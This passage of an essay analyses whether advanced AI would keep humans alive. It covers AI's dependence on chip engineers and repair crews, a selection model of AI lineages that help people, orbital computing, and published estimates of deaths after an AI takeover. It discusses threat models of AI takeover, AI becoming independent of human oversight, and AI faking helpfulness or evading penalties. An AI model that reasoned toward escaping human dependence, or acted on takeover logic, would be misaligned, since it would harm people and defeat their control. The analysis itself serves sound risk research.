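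A modern version of the argument replaces the sheep with bees. In 10,000 BC, unusually clever bees might have worried that humans would one day wipe them out. They would have worried too much, because people need pollination and so have a reason to keep bees alive. An AI system might similarly find people useful, or keep them in case they became useful later. On this argument, greater ability makes cooperation and avoidance easier as well as attack, so it need not make attack more likely. But greater ability also leaves the weaker side with less to offer. A system that could run a chip factory alone would find it easier to cooperate with people but have less reason to do so.

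Beekeepers maintain tens of millions of honeybee colonies, but the rusty patched bumblebee, a wild pollinator once common in the eastern United States, has vanished from most of its range. A farmer who sprays insecticide gets all of the extra crops but bears only part of the loss of pollinators, because neighbouring farms share it. Each farmer therefore has only a weak reason to protect bees, even though farmers as a group need them. Similarly, AI systems could all need people while no single system gains from looking after them.

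### What AI still needs from people

Chips are probably the hardest thing for AI to make without people. *The Silicon Leash*, an essay on a personal blog, estimates that a superintelligence would depend on human chip makers for at least 10 to 20 years. One company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and it relies on more than 5,000 suppliers. Each machine costs $180 million to $380 million. A factory that uses them costs $20 billion to $40 billion and takes three to five years to build.

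Running such a factory well takes engineers' knowledge as well as money and machines. TSMC and Samsung, the leading contract chip makers, use the same ASML equipment. But according to the essay, more than 90 percent of the chips from TSMC's 3-nanometre process worked in 2025, compared with about 50 percent of Samsung's. The essay attributes the difference to knowledge that engineers never wrote down, such as which tool runs slightly hot. TSMC sent engineers for its Arizona factory to Taiwan for 12 to 18 months of training. An AI that took over by force would lose the cooperation of the people who have this knowledge.

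It is uncertain how long AI will lack this knowledge. According to the same essay, the software that manages stock for Amazon and Walmart has learned unwritten knowledge from data. A chip factory's sensors also record a great deal of data.

*The Silicon Leash* argues that AI needs people as customers too. If AI put a third of workers out of a job, those workers would buy fewer phones and cars, and chip factories can't survive at half capacity. The essay puts the minimum at about $300 billion of chip-related spending a year. This dependence looks weaker than AI's dependence on engineers, because AI companies already buy so many chips themselves. The essay replies that firms making specialised chemicals also need customers in other industries, but a rich AI company could pay them to keep a production line open.

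AI also needs people to supply its electricity. Crews restore power lines after storms, drill for gas, and inspect and refuel power stations. Electricians, pipefitters and crane operators build AI's data centres.

Computers break often and need constant repair. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips in 2024, unexpected problems, mostly faulty hardware, interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days. Software handled nearly all of the restarts without much human help, so AI can already do some of its own repairs, but technicians still have to replace dead parts.

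AI depends on particular people. ASML and TSMC together employ roughly 130,000 people, or about 0.002 percent of humanity. An AI that needed their skills would have no direct reason to feed a retired bus driver. But engineers need farmers, doctors and teachers, and they could refuse to work for a system that let their parents starve. So the protection extends beyond the people with the skills, but it weakens the less connected someone is to them.

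### How far robots reduce the need

Robots would have to take over this physical work before AI could do without people. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that controls robots. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), a humanoid robot using the model worked on active production lines at two Mercedes-Benz plants, one in Germany and one in Hungary. It took metal brackets from bins and put them into trays in the order each car required, with a success rate of 96 percent.

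That is impressive for a pilot, but repairs usually have many steps. If each step succeeded 96 percent of the time and any single mistake ruined the job, a 20-step repair would succeed only 44 percent of the time (0.96²⁰). Robots can correct some mistakes, and the one at Mercedes-Benz dealt with gaps in the trays by itself.

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested whether general-purpose language models could direct a simulated humanoid robot. The models wrote code to move it, while a separate controller kept it balanced. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, completing 61 of 100 attempts across ten household and industrial tasks. All nine models could walk the robot around packages in a warehouse. None got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts they put only five dishes into a dishwasher rack. The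 main difficulty was grasping. In every successful attempt to shelve a box, the robot pressed it between its palms.

Some of the weakness may be easy to fix. Laurente-Ticong reports that in a separate experiment with real robot arms, better control software, with no change to the model, let Astra stand three bottles upright in all ten attempts instead of five. The median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and the average cost of running the model fell from $164 to $13.

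Other evidence is mixed. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise an already trained controller. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* notes that the first version of Astra had to pause for seconds between movements and was too large to run on board a robot. Most industrial robots still follow a script or a remote human operator, according to Epoch AI. But in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the test's designer admits that he badly underestimated the machines. He had expected inserting a key or spreading peanut butter to require a sense of touch, but robots learned to do both from video alone.

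At the end of 2026, robots can do some repetitive handling work but can't maintain a power grid or a chip factory, so AI still depends heavily on people for repairs. That dependence doesn't by itself show that AI has a reason to help people.

### When helping people pays

Lo and Zhao built a mathematical model to study whether AI's dependence on people would protect them. Its basic unit is an AI instance, the fixed amount of computing needed to run one copy of a standard AI model. A lineage is a family of instances that inherit the same tendency to help people. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which lasts a few months to a year.

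In a normal cycle, an instance that ignores people earns enough to finance m instances in the next cycle. An instance that helps people gives up a fraction c of those earnings and finances only m(1 − c). Helping people does not by itself recover this cost, because healthier and more capable people benefit the whole AI population, including lineages that did nothing for them. A farmer who protects bees faces the same problem, since neighboring farms also benefit from the pollination.

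Failures that hit many AI instances at once can make it worthwhile for them to help people. Copies of an AI model have the same weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and often share hardware and a power supply. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, and one serious fault could disable that many together. In the mathematical model, a failure hits every instance in a given cycle with probability p, and instances survive only if someone repairs them. People repair a helpful instance with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s. They repair only helpful instances if s = 1, and are equally likely to repair either kind if s = 0.5.

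Helping therefore works like insurance, with c as the premium. To see how much helping is worthwhile, suppose that c = 0.10 and p = 0.02, which means one failure in 50 cycles on average. Suppose also that people repair only helpful instances, that each repaired instance continues as one instance, and that AI can't repair itself. The table shows the size of each lineage after 49 normal cycles and one failure, as a percentage of the size that a lineage with c = 0 and no failures would have reached.

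| Share of instances that help | After 49 normal cycles | After the failure as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 61% | 6.1% |
| 0.2 | 37% | 7.4% |
| 0.5 | 8.1% | 4.0% |
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.6% |

The lineage that never helps people grows fastest until the failure destroys it. The lineage that always helps survives intact, but it uses more resources than it should on protecting itself against the failure. A lineage in which a fifth of the instances help ends up largest, and natural selection favours it even though no AI system plans ahead or cares about people.

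Lo and Zhao derive a general formula for the favoured share, f, when people offer only repairs:

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)h/(2s − 1)

Here h is AI's ability to repair itself divided by people's ability to repair it, and s is above 0.5. A negative result means a share of 0, and a result above 1 means a share of 1. The first term is the value of the insurance, which rises with the risk of failure and falls as an instance has to give up more to help. The second is the loss from people's mistakes, since an instance that gets repaired anyway doesn't need to help. The third is the loss from self-repair.

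With p = 0.02, c = 0.10 and s = 1, the second term disappears and the formula becomes f = 0.20 − 0.98h. Suppose people need a helpful share of at least 0.15 to avoid decline once AI is very abundant.

| Self-repair relative to human repair (h) | Share that helps (f) | Enough for people? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | Yes |
| 0.02 | 0.18 | Yes |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | Barely |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | No |
| 0.20 | 0.004 | No |
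| Above about 0.204 | 0 | No |

Helpfulness disappears once AI can do about a fifth as much repair as people can, but people can begin to decline long before that. Once AI's self-repair exceeds about 5 percent of human repair, too few instances help, and people decline if AI without human repair can also grow faster than they do. Many AI systems could still be helpful throughout the decline.

A requirement of 0.15 is also optimistic, because with 15 helpful instances for every 85 that ignore people, each helpful one must do nearly six times as much good as an unhelpful one does harm. If a helpful instance did only as much good as an unhelpful one does harm, people would need a share of about 0.5, far above the maximum of 0.20 in this example.

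People's mistakes in identifying helpful AI matter almost as much as self-repair. If AI can't repair itself but people identify helpful instances only 95 percent of the time, the favoured share falls from 0.20 to about 0.146. Below an accuracy of about 85.5 percent, the share is zero. Employers, teachers and auditors often judge people less accurately than that, and some AI systems are good at appearing helpful.

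### How the protection can wear away

If a lineage develops its own means of repair, it can insure itself against failure either by helping people, who restore its instances in return, or by spending on self-repair. Selection favours whichever provides more repair for the same spending. In Lo and Zhao's version with investment, helping drops to zero as soon as self-repair provides more, rather than declining gradually as the technology improves. With perfect targeting and a cost of 0.10, this happens when a tenth of an instance's earnings would bring back more instances after a failure if spent on self-repair than if spent on helping people.

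Growth can have the same effect without any new technology. If people can repair only a fixed number of instances after each failure, every instance's chance of repair falls as the AI population grows. In the example above, if self-repair starts at 1 percent of human repair, the favoured share drops below 0.15 once the AI population has grown about fivefold and reaches zero at about twentyfold. A population that doubled every year would grow twentyfold in a little over four years. The loss is permanent if AI can keep growing without human repair. If it can't, failures repeatedly shrink the population, and in one of the paper's simulations helpfulness returns each time.

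People may also stop checking which AI systems are helpful before repairing them. Checking takes effort, and everyone benefits from better-behaved AI whether or not they check. Lo and Zhao assume that people inherit a tendency either to check before repairing or to repair indiscriminately. If the benefits reach everyone equally, the indiscriminate people do better and eventually replace the careful ones. AI then gains nothing by helping, and if it can outgrow people on its own, people die out.

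Careful people who receive some extra benefit can survive, but only if enough others are careful too, because a few careful people have too little influence on AI to gain anything. Similarly, a boycott requires each customer to give something up and works only if many join. Governments often solve such problems by taxing everyone to pay for inspectors, as they do with food safety. Assuming that people inherit these habits therefore makes this threat look more inevitable than it is.

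People might escape decline by growing quickly at the start. In another version of the model, a larger human population can do more repairs, so AI has more reason to help people, and that help lets them multiply. AI can also win this race, and then people become fewer, repair less and receive even less help. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations with the same starting conditions but different random failures, and humans won within ten human generations in 52 percent of them. AI had five failures in the first human generation of one run that ended well for people, compared with one failure in a run that ended badly. Frequent early failures slow AI's growth, so unreliable AI could be safer for people than reliable AI during the early overlap.

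### If AI cannot repair itself

People fare much better if AI cannot repair itself at all and human repair shrinks along with the human population. AI can still harm people when too few instances help. But as people become scarcer and repair less, each failure destroys more of the AI population. AI then does less harm, so the human population stops declining. Lo and Zhao prove that under these conditions the human population does not dwindle to zero.

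Butler was right to this extent, but the mechanism involves no kindness. In one simulation, a fifth of the AI instances helped people, who needed help from about a third. AI multiplied and people declined until AI collapsed for lack of repairs. People then recovered, and AI began growing again. The proof doesn't rule out crashes like this one, and a real population might not recover from them.

AI's dependence on people stops protecting them as soon as AI can repair itself well enough to keep growing alone. Present AI still depends on people for nearly all repairs. Software already restarts itself after most faults, but it cannot replace a burnt-out chip or a fallen power line.

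### What the model leaves out

People now give AI much more than repairs, since they also pay for it every day, mostly for systems that do something useful. Lo and Zhao allow for this with B, a reward that people can add in normal cycles, measured as a fraction of an instance's usual earnings. With perfect targeting, the insurance term becomes p/(c − B). In the example, a reward of 0.05 doubles the favoured share to 0.40 when AI can't repair itself. A reward of 0.10 fully offsets what an instance gives up by helping, so selection favours helping all the time, however good AI becomes at self-repair.

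Ordinary customers may therefore protect people better than repair crews do. This protection lasts only while people have something AI can use, and falling wages would weaken it. Customers also reward only what they notice, and many would pay for a system that writes good reports without ever learning that it had strained their town's water supply.

Unlike the Lotka–Volterra equations, the model has no shared supply of land or energy, and when people and AI coexist in it, both can multiply without limit. Competition for farmland or electricity enters only indirectly, as part of the harm that unhelpful instances do, so the model can't show how scarce these resources would have to become before people suffered.

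It also assumes that the instances in a lineage decide independently whether to help. Systems that coordinate would all help or all refuse in any given cycle, so the lineage could no longer protect itself by having a fifth of them help. With p = 0.02, c = 0.10 and perfect targeting, selection would then favour full helpfulness if AI's self-repair were below about 0.6 percent of human repair, and no helpfulness above that level.

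Selection may also take too long to matter. When Lo and Zhao started with mostly helpful populations and then changed the incentives, the typical population took 600 to 2,200 cycles to approach the newly favoured share, or 12 to 45 human generations at 50 cycles each. AI systems could keep behaving well for decades after good behaviour stopped benefiting them. Over the next 20 years, developers' deliberate design choices will probably matter more than selection among lineages.

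Nobody knows realistic values for p, c or s. Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 combinations from illustrative ranges, with no self-repair and no rewards, and enough AI helped in only 2.4 percent. A reward of 0.20 raised this to 36.4 percent. Relaxing the ranges for the cost of helping, the frequency of failures, the accuracy of targeting and the amount of help people need raised it to 99.7 percent. These results suggest that several things have to go right together, though the percentages are not odds of survival. Lo and Zhao also find that overly harsh penalties for unhelpful AI can encourage faking or evasion, and that the effect of penalties can fade once people lose control.

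Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, is more hopeful. In his simulations, people and AI that supply each other's needs coexist stably, with almost no domination, when institutions govern the relationship. Too little governance can lead to domination, though an excess can suppress useful development. But he models governance as a stabilising force, so its success is partly an assumption. Lo and Zhao's work on free riding addresses the harder problem of whether people would keep contributing to governance.

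### Rivals that spend less on people

Competition could weaken the protection even if nobody wanted to harm people. *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, a November 2023 opinion article in Scientific American, describes two hypothetical countries run by AI, where people no longer contribute to the economy. One tries to meet its people's every wish. The other spends less on people and more on resources and technology, so it grows stronger, may conquer the first, and may eventually get rid of its own people too.

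Suppose, for example, that the countries start out equal and earn 10 percent a year on whatever they reinvest. If one spends 20 percent of its output on people, the other spends 5 percent, and both reinvest the rest, they grow by 8 and 9.5 percent a year. After 50 years, the second is twice as large as the first. If they earn 30 percent a year instead, the second becomes twice as large in about 19 years.

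The outcome is very different if supporting people costs a fixed amount. Suppose the two countries each start with an output of 100, and one spends 20 units a year on its people while the other spends 5, however rich they become. The less generous country is then never more than 19 percent larger, because supporting people soon takes a negligible share of either country's output. A lead of that size would seldom make conquest worthwhile. So the danger is greatest if the cost of supporting people grows as fast as the economy, for instance because the land they live on becomes more valuable for other uses.

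Countries could also agree on a minimum level of support, though a country that expected its rival to cheat might cheat first. Scientific American recommends that people keep a role in the economy. That would help, but rivalry between companies or states can remove that role.

Lo and Zhao cite two related arguments. Hendrycks (2023) examines how competition among AI developers can favour systems that preserve themselves and acquire resources. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe how increasing reliance on AI may gradually erode human influence.

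Relying on AI could also remove the human skills that AI depends on. Suppose a utility company lets AI diagnose every fault and stops training engineers to do it. Its costs fall, and its competitors have to do the same. In the earlier example, if self-repair is a tenth of human repair and human capacity then halves, the favoured share of helpful AI falls from about 0.10 to 0.004, even though AI hasn't improved. Keeping some engineers in practice would preserve the skills, but it would look wasteful in most years, and a company facing cheaper rivals would be tempted to stop.

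### Could people and AI become one?

Some organisms have become so dependent on each other that they stopped being separate organisms. The mitochondria that power human cells descend from free-living bacteria, and neither the cells nor the mitochondria can now live alone. Biologists call such a change a major evolutionary transition. Rainey and Hochberg (2025), whom Lo and Zhao also cite, consider whether humans and AI could make such a transition together. If they did, competition between them would make little sense, because they would depend on each other as a person's heart and lungs do.

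Mitochondria and their hosts largely share the same interests because they reproduce together, so a mitochondrion that killed its host would usually leave no descendants. But people and AI reproduce separately. A company can make a million copies of a model without anyone having a child, and a family can have children without using AI. A model can also move to another company if its owner goes bankrupt, whereas a mitochondrion can't easily find another host.

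People and AI would come closer to being a single unit if their growth depended on each other. For example, a town might own an AI system that received more computing power only as the town's residents did better. The system would then lose by neglecting them, unless it could take the computing power for itself or earn more elsewhere.

Such a merger could also leave people with very little independence. Human mitochondria have lost or transferred nearly all of their ancestors' genes and now carry instructions for only 13 proteins. Cells routinely break down damaged mitochondria and recycle the parts.

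## Would AI move on to resources that people do not need?

People and AI would not have to merge or depend on each other if AI came to rely on resources that people have little use for. The most plausible candidate is sunlight in space. Bardi notes that a surface facing the Sun near the Earth constantly receives 1,360 watts per square metre, while the best sites on the ground average about 200 because of night, weather and other losses. He estimates the practical advantage at ten to fifteen times, while Google, which is testing computers in orbit, estimates it at up to eight.

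Minerals also exist beyond Earth. The Moon's surface is rich in silicon and aluminium, and asteroids contain iron and nickel that could be extracted without lifting them out of a deep gravity well. But Bardi admits that nobody has the data to say whether AI would find better ores there. He expects some mining on Earth to continue because the planet's geology has concentrated metals into convenient deposits.

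Philip Johnston, who builds orbital data centres and so has an interest in the answer, says in an interview with Murphy in *Forecast 2050* that he expects people to use the resources of the Moon and then the asteroids in 20 to 30 years. Until then, an AI running on sunlight in orbit would still need chips, solar panels and rockets made on Earth. Moving to orbit would therefore reduce the strain on power grids long before it reduced the strain on the supply of memory chips.

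### Schmidhuber and the ants

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose neural networks helped make speech recognition and machine translation practical, has argued for years that AI will leave Earth. In the lecture *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he said that AI systems with their own goals would go to outer space, because most matter and energy is there and "not our little tiny biosphere." According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Circa 2016*, he told a 2016 audience that trillions of self-replicating robot factories would be at work in the asteroid belt by 2050.

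His other argument is about goals. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he says that "most beings are mostly interested in those who are similar to themselves", because those are the ones they can collaborate or compete with. Politicians watch other politicians, and frogs watch other frogs. Superintelligent AI systems would likewise attend mainly to one another. People are cleverer than ants but have not set out to kill them all, and he says that ants together still weigh about as much as people. (Later research put the figure at about a fifth.)

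The comparison with ants is reassuring only about deliberate extermination. A builder can destroy an ants' nest by pouring concrete over it without having any interest in ants. Ants survive because they are tiny, breed quickly and can live on scraps, whereas each person needs a fair-sized field to supply their food.

Schmidhuber is less reassuring in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, where he predicts that users will give AI systems many different goals that often partly conflict with people's goals, and that physical resources will help determine which systems multiply. If so, the systems that spread will tend to be those that gather resources well, wherever the resources are.

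At other times he has suggested that AI would want people around. He proposed giving a superintelligence the single goal of finding simple explanations for what it observes, and expected it to value people because they produce science and art. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply in *Taking the AI's Perspective*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that such a machine could generate endless complicated-looking data from a short starting number and then reveal the number. Each time, it would get a simple explanation millions of times faster than by waiting for people to discover or paint something. This reply works against an AI with only that goal, but it doesn't show that an AI with many goals would have no use for people. It does show how easily someone can assume that because people would be useful to an AI, keeping them would be the best use of the same resources.

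### What is in orbit at the end of 2026

The move to space has begun on a very small scale. The startup Starcloud launched one Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025 and trained a small model on it. On 1 October 2026, Google launched a refrigerator-sized satellite with four of its own AI chips, which together have about the power of one server, according to Scripps News' *Could AI data centers run in space?*. Google had first exposed the chips to five years' worth of space radiation in a laboratory, and restarting them usually fixed the resulting errors.

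Jewett (2026) reports in *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin* that Google has since booked a heavy rocket for more satellites. Another startup, Orbital, plans its first test satellite for April 2027, according to TelecomTV's *Orbital unveils plan to trial space datacentres*.

In late November, the American government authorised SpaceX to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, according to AFP's *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to 1 million orbital data-center satellites* (2026). That is about 59 times the number of satellites in orbit when the company applied in January. Wall's *The heart of Starmind* (2026) reports that Nvidia then announced a version of its computing hardware for these satellites, which SpaceX calls Starmind. SpaceX says it will put the first of these computers in orbit in 2027.

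*Musk predicts more AI capacity will be in orbit than on earth* (Ma, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, expects AI capacity in orbit to exceed capacity on the ground within five years. My guess is that the AI chips now in orbit draw ten kilowatts in all. If so, that power would have to double about 22 times by early 2031 to reach 50 gigawatts, or once every ten weeks. The first few doublings would be easy, since a single rocket could carry many times what is in orbit now. The last would require launching 25 gigawatts of equipment in ten weeks.

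### Cost, launches and heat

Rick Ward, the founder of a company that makes small computers for satellites, says that computing in orbit costs far more today than on the ground. He expects the first customers to be those who need to process satellite images in orbit (Saxena, 2026, *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute*). Musk has said that orbit will be the cheapest place to train AI within two or three years. Formosa Deportiva's *SpaceX launches Google AI chips into orbit* reports that other experts doubt this because rockets are scarce and expensive.

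By a rough calculation, launch would have to cost less than about $350 a kilogram before free sunlight in orbit saved enough on electricity to cover it, and that leaves out the cost of building the satellite. The calculation assumes that a satellite weighs 10 kilograms for each kilowatt it supplies to its chips, which would be very light by present standards. On the ground, a kilowatt for five years costs about $3,500 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Launching 10 kilograms costs $30,000 at $3,000 a kilogram, roughly the list price for a full Falcon 9 rocket.

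The number of flights needed is also daunting. If each of SpaceX's million satellites weighed a tonne and supplied 100 kilowatts, the fleet would supply 100 gigawatts, about what the world's data centres are likely to use in 2030. A rocket that carried 100 tonnes would have to fly 10,000 times to launch them all. In 2025, rockets of all sizes made roughly 300 orbital launches.

Heat is a separate difficulty, because a vacuum has no air or water to carry it away and a satellite can cool itself only by radiating. Each megawatt of computing needs about 13,000 square feet of radiator (1,200 square metres), and a gigawatt needs more than a square kilometre. Google's four chips can run for only about 15 minutes before they have to stop and cool. The problem is more the radiators' weight than whether they could work at all, since the solar panels for a megawatt would take up more than twice as much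 area. Radiators can also be smaller if they run hotter, since a 10 percent rise in absolute temperature lets them shed 46 percent more heat, but the chips then have to tolerate the higher temperature.

Electricity is a small part of what AI costs. Chips that draw one kilowatt cost roughly ten times as much as the electricity they use in five years, so if the price of electricity doubled, an AI company's costs would rise by less than a tenth. A household would feel the same increase much more. AI companies can therefore keep outbidding other buyers for power on the ground for a long time before the price of electricity drives them into orbit.

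Political resistance to sharing resources with AI might bring niche divergence forward. Voters in ten American states backed restrictions on data centres on 3 November, and satellite executives told Saxena that this strengthened their case.

### How long the overlap could last

One way to estimate the length of the overlap is to work out how long AI could grow before it ran out of room on Earth. Data centres drew an average of about 47 gigawatts in 2024. On the International Energy Agency's projected path, that rises to about 62 gigawatts in 2026 and 108 in 2030.

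About 174,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth. One percent of that, 1,740 terawatts, is a reasonable upper limit for AI's power use on the ground, because solar farms with today's yields would have to cover all of the world's land to produce it. Nuclear reactors would not raise the limit much. They turn only about a third of their heat into electricity, so if they supplied 1,740 terawatts of electricity, their heat would warm the planet more than twice as strongly as a doubling of the carbon dioxide in the air. Waste heat released in space need not warm the Earth, so near this limit, physical constraints alone would give AI a reason to leave the Earth.

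The limit is about 28,000 times what data centres use in 2026, or just under 15 doublings. Solar panels would cover as much area as all cropland after about 11 doublings.

| Doubling time | Comparable growth | Years until panels match all cropland | Years until the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 2.3 percent a year | 340 | 450 |
| 5 years | Data centres to 2030, as projected | 57 | 74 |
| 3 years | World solar power, 2021 to 2024 | 34 | 44 |
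| 1 year | None for a large industry | 11 | 15 |
| 6 months | None for a large industry | 6 | 7 |

The slowest growth rate comes from *The future of growth*, in which Vinding doubts that growth will speed up. He cites the physicist Tom Murphy's calculation for all human energy use, which is already hundreds of times that of data centres. If this energy use grew by even 2.3 percent a year, solar panels would have to cover all land in under 350 years to supply it. Growth that looks modest would eventually make land scarce, with or without AI.

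Exponential growth also gives little warning. When panels cover as much area as all cropland, they are fewer than four doublings from covering all land. If AI's power use doubled every year, AI would go from a small industry to the largest user of land in about a decade, with most of the change in the last three years.

AI need not fill the Earth before it leaves, so these are upper limits on the overlap at each growth rate. Suppose instead that power use on the ground starts at 62 gigawatts and doubles every two years, while power use in orbit starts at 10 kilowatts and doubles every six months. Power use in orbit would catch up in about 15 years. By then, data centres on the ground would use about 11 terawatts, more than three times the world's present electricity consumption. Their solar farms would cover about a million square kilometres, an area the size of Egypt.

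Those solar panels would displace few people in the Sahara, but on farmland they would take about 7 percent of the world's crops. Based on estimates of how biofuel affects grain prices, that loss would raise the price of grain by nearly half. The harm in this period depends more on where companies put the panels, which governments can decide, than on how much power AI uses.

### Forecasts of fast growth

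Some forecasters expect mines and factories to double in a year or less because robots could build more robots. Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*, reports Schmidhuber's view that robots able to use every tool that people use could found a "civilization of machines" that copies and improves itself. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra describes a similar threshold, at which AI becomes self-sufficient because it can run, without any human work, the mines, factories and power stations it needs to keep growing. She adds that such a system would have to take in more and more physical resources as it expanded.

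Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expects superintelligent systems to create a robot economy within months. He told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that they would do this partly by converting car factories, as governments converted factories to make weapons in wartime.

His group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, moved its forecast dates much earlier. It reports unanimous agreement within the team that wrote it that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development a great deal. It gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

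Fast AI research would not necessarily bring fast industrial growth, because a new chip factory takes years to build and the robots of late 2026 can't reliably load a dishwasher. If the group is right about software and Kokotajlo is wrong about robots, AI could do most office work by 2028 while its demand for land and power still grew by only 15 to 40 percent a year. The overlap in work would then become severe at once, and the overlap in inputs would last for decades. Very fast industrial growth would shorten the overlap but not necessarily make it safer, because people and governments would have only a few years to respond.

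### Would a superintelligence leave the Earth its sunlight?

Moving into space would give AI more resources but no reason to stop using the ones it already had. In the most extreme version of this objection, AI builds a Dyson shell, a swarm of solar collectors dense enough to catch nearly all of the Sun's light. In 2013, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg worked out how self-replicating machines might build one by taking Mercury apart. The work would take 31 years, but the machines would move most of the material in the last four, so sunlight on Earth would hardly change until near the end.

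In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky (2024) calculates that a superintelligence collecting the Sun's light would give up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of it by letting the Earth's share through. The same share of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who would like it. Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence with no interest in people would not spare them the light either. People could not buy the light, because the superintelligence could use it to produce something it valued more than anything people could make with it.

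Yudkowsky's figure is a minimum because it treats the Sun as a point, when the Sun is 109 times as wide as the Earth. At Mercury's distance, a gap that left the Earth in full sunlight would take up about 14 millionths of the shell, and collectors would have to keep moving aside as the Earth orbited. Collectors further out could catch most of the light that passed through the gap and missed the Earth. Under any of these assumptions, only a tiny share of the Sun's light would go uncollected.

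Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would want all that energy, because companies will not stop at an AI that is content with a few solar panels when a more driven one earns them more money. If there are many superintelligences, only one of them has to keep expanding for the argument to hold.

Yudkowsky deliberately limits his argument to answering people who think that the size of the solar system makes AI safe even if it cares nothing for people. He points out that the size would hardly matter if AI did care. Eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, or five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, although growing food in fields takes far more.

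Soares (2023) argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an indifferent AI could use both the Sun and living things, since plants and animals contain energy. This motive is weak, because all life on Earth holds roughly as much energy as the planet receives from the Sun in a day or two. Burning it would help only an AI in a great hurry.

He also gives a reason unrelated to energy. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, and the first might choose direct conflict, removing those people rather than facing a rival. A commenter replied that even several superintelligent guards for every person would take a negligible share of such an AI's resources.

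### How little concern would be enough

The fact that an AI would give up so little by sparing the Earth can also be a reason to expect that it would spare people. In a comment on Soares's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. A trillionth of the world's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting wildlife they will never see and on honouring gods that other people worship. Even a faint preference for keeping people alive could therefore be enough for an AI to spare them.

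Christiano thought that pollution and heat from very fast industrial growth were more likely to kill people than a Dyson shell. He guessed that keeping the Earth habitable would delay that growth by about a month. An AI that plans to settle other galaxies would lose almost nothing by waiting that long. The expansion of the universe carries galaxies permanently out of reach, but a year's delay loses only about two parts in ten billion of what is reachable now.

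Soares had argued in the post that making an AI care about people even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as making it fully share human values. In his reply to Christiano, he called it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something like people, but he thought it might then replace people with a version it preferred. People have done this with animals, for example by breeding pugs from wolves, and the popularity of pugs does not benefit wolves.

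In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates the chance that people would survive an industrial expansion by AI systems that had already seized effectively all power against their developers' intentions. He thinks it about 85 percent likely that the systems would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they cared a little or because someone else, such as an alien civilisation, might reward them for it. He gives a 20 percent chance that a small motive would not be enough. Together these estimates imply about a 70 percent chance that people survive for this reason. He raises that figure somewhat because the systems might care a lot or might not want to expand quickly.

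Greenblatt estimates about a 25 percent chance of human extinction after an AI takeover. He attributes 15 percentage points to industrial expansion, about 5 to the takeover itself, and about 4 to a wish to kill or drastically alter people. In the cases without extinction, he expects roughly 35 percent of people to die, so on average a takeover would kill about half of humanity. He calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. One commenter put the chance of AI caring about people even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent, which would make extinction much more likely.

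Survival would also guarantee little about how people lived. Greenblatt notes that an AI with only a weak motive to keep people alive might boil the oceans and keep them in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software, because that would take fewer resources than preserving the Earth.

John Clark Levin, who also writes about AI risk, disagrees with Greenblatt mainly about how likely intermediate death tolls are. He gives a 63 percent chance that superintelligence kills less than 1 percent of people, 29 percent that it kills everyone or leaves only a few in zoo-like conditions, and 8 percent for everything in between. Unlike Greenblatt's, these figures don't assume an AI takeover. If one happens, Levin expects about 89 percent of people to die.

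He thinks people would fight if they saw that the oceans were about to boil. They would either win early or give the AI a reason to exterminate them, so few outcomes would leave half of humanity alive. He also compares takeovers to air accidents. Most air accidents kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everybody on board.

The point about resistance is persuasive, so large-scale competition for resources would probably not stay peaceful. The comparison with aircraft is weaker, because passengers share a single crash while people are spread over every continent. Many disasters have killed a large part of a population but not all of it, including the Black Death, which killed perhaps a third to a half of Europeans. Levin therefore seems overconfident in giving the middle range a low probability, especially if machines displaced people region by region.

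### Extinction as a side effect of industry

Industrial growth could kill people even if no AI seizes power. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes how this might happen without anyone intending it. In its scenario, robots become common assistants from 2027, and some countries give them legal rights. In 2030 robots join the workforce as legal persons. They soon do almost all paid work, become the economy's main customers and outnumber human voters.

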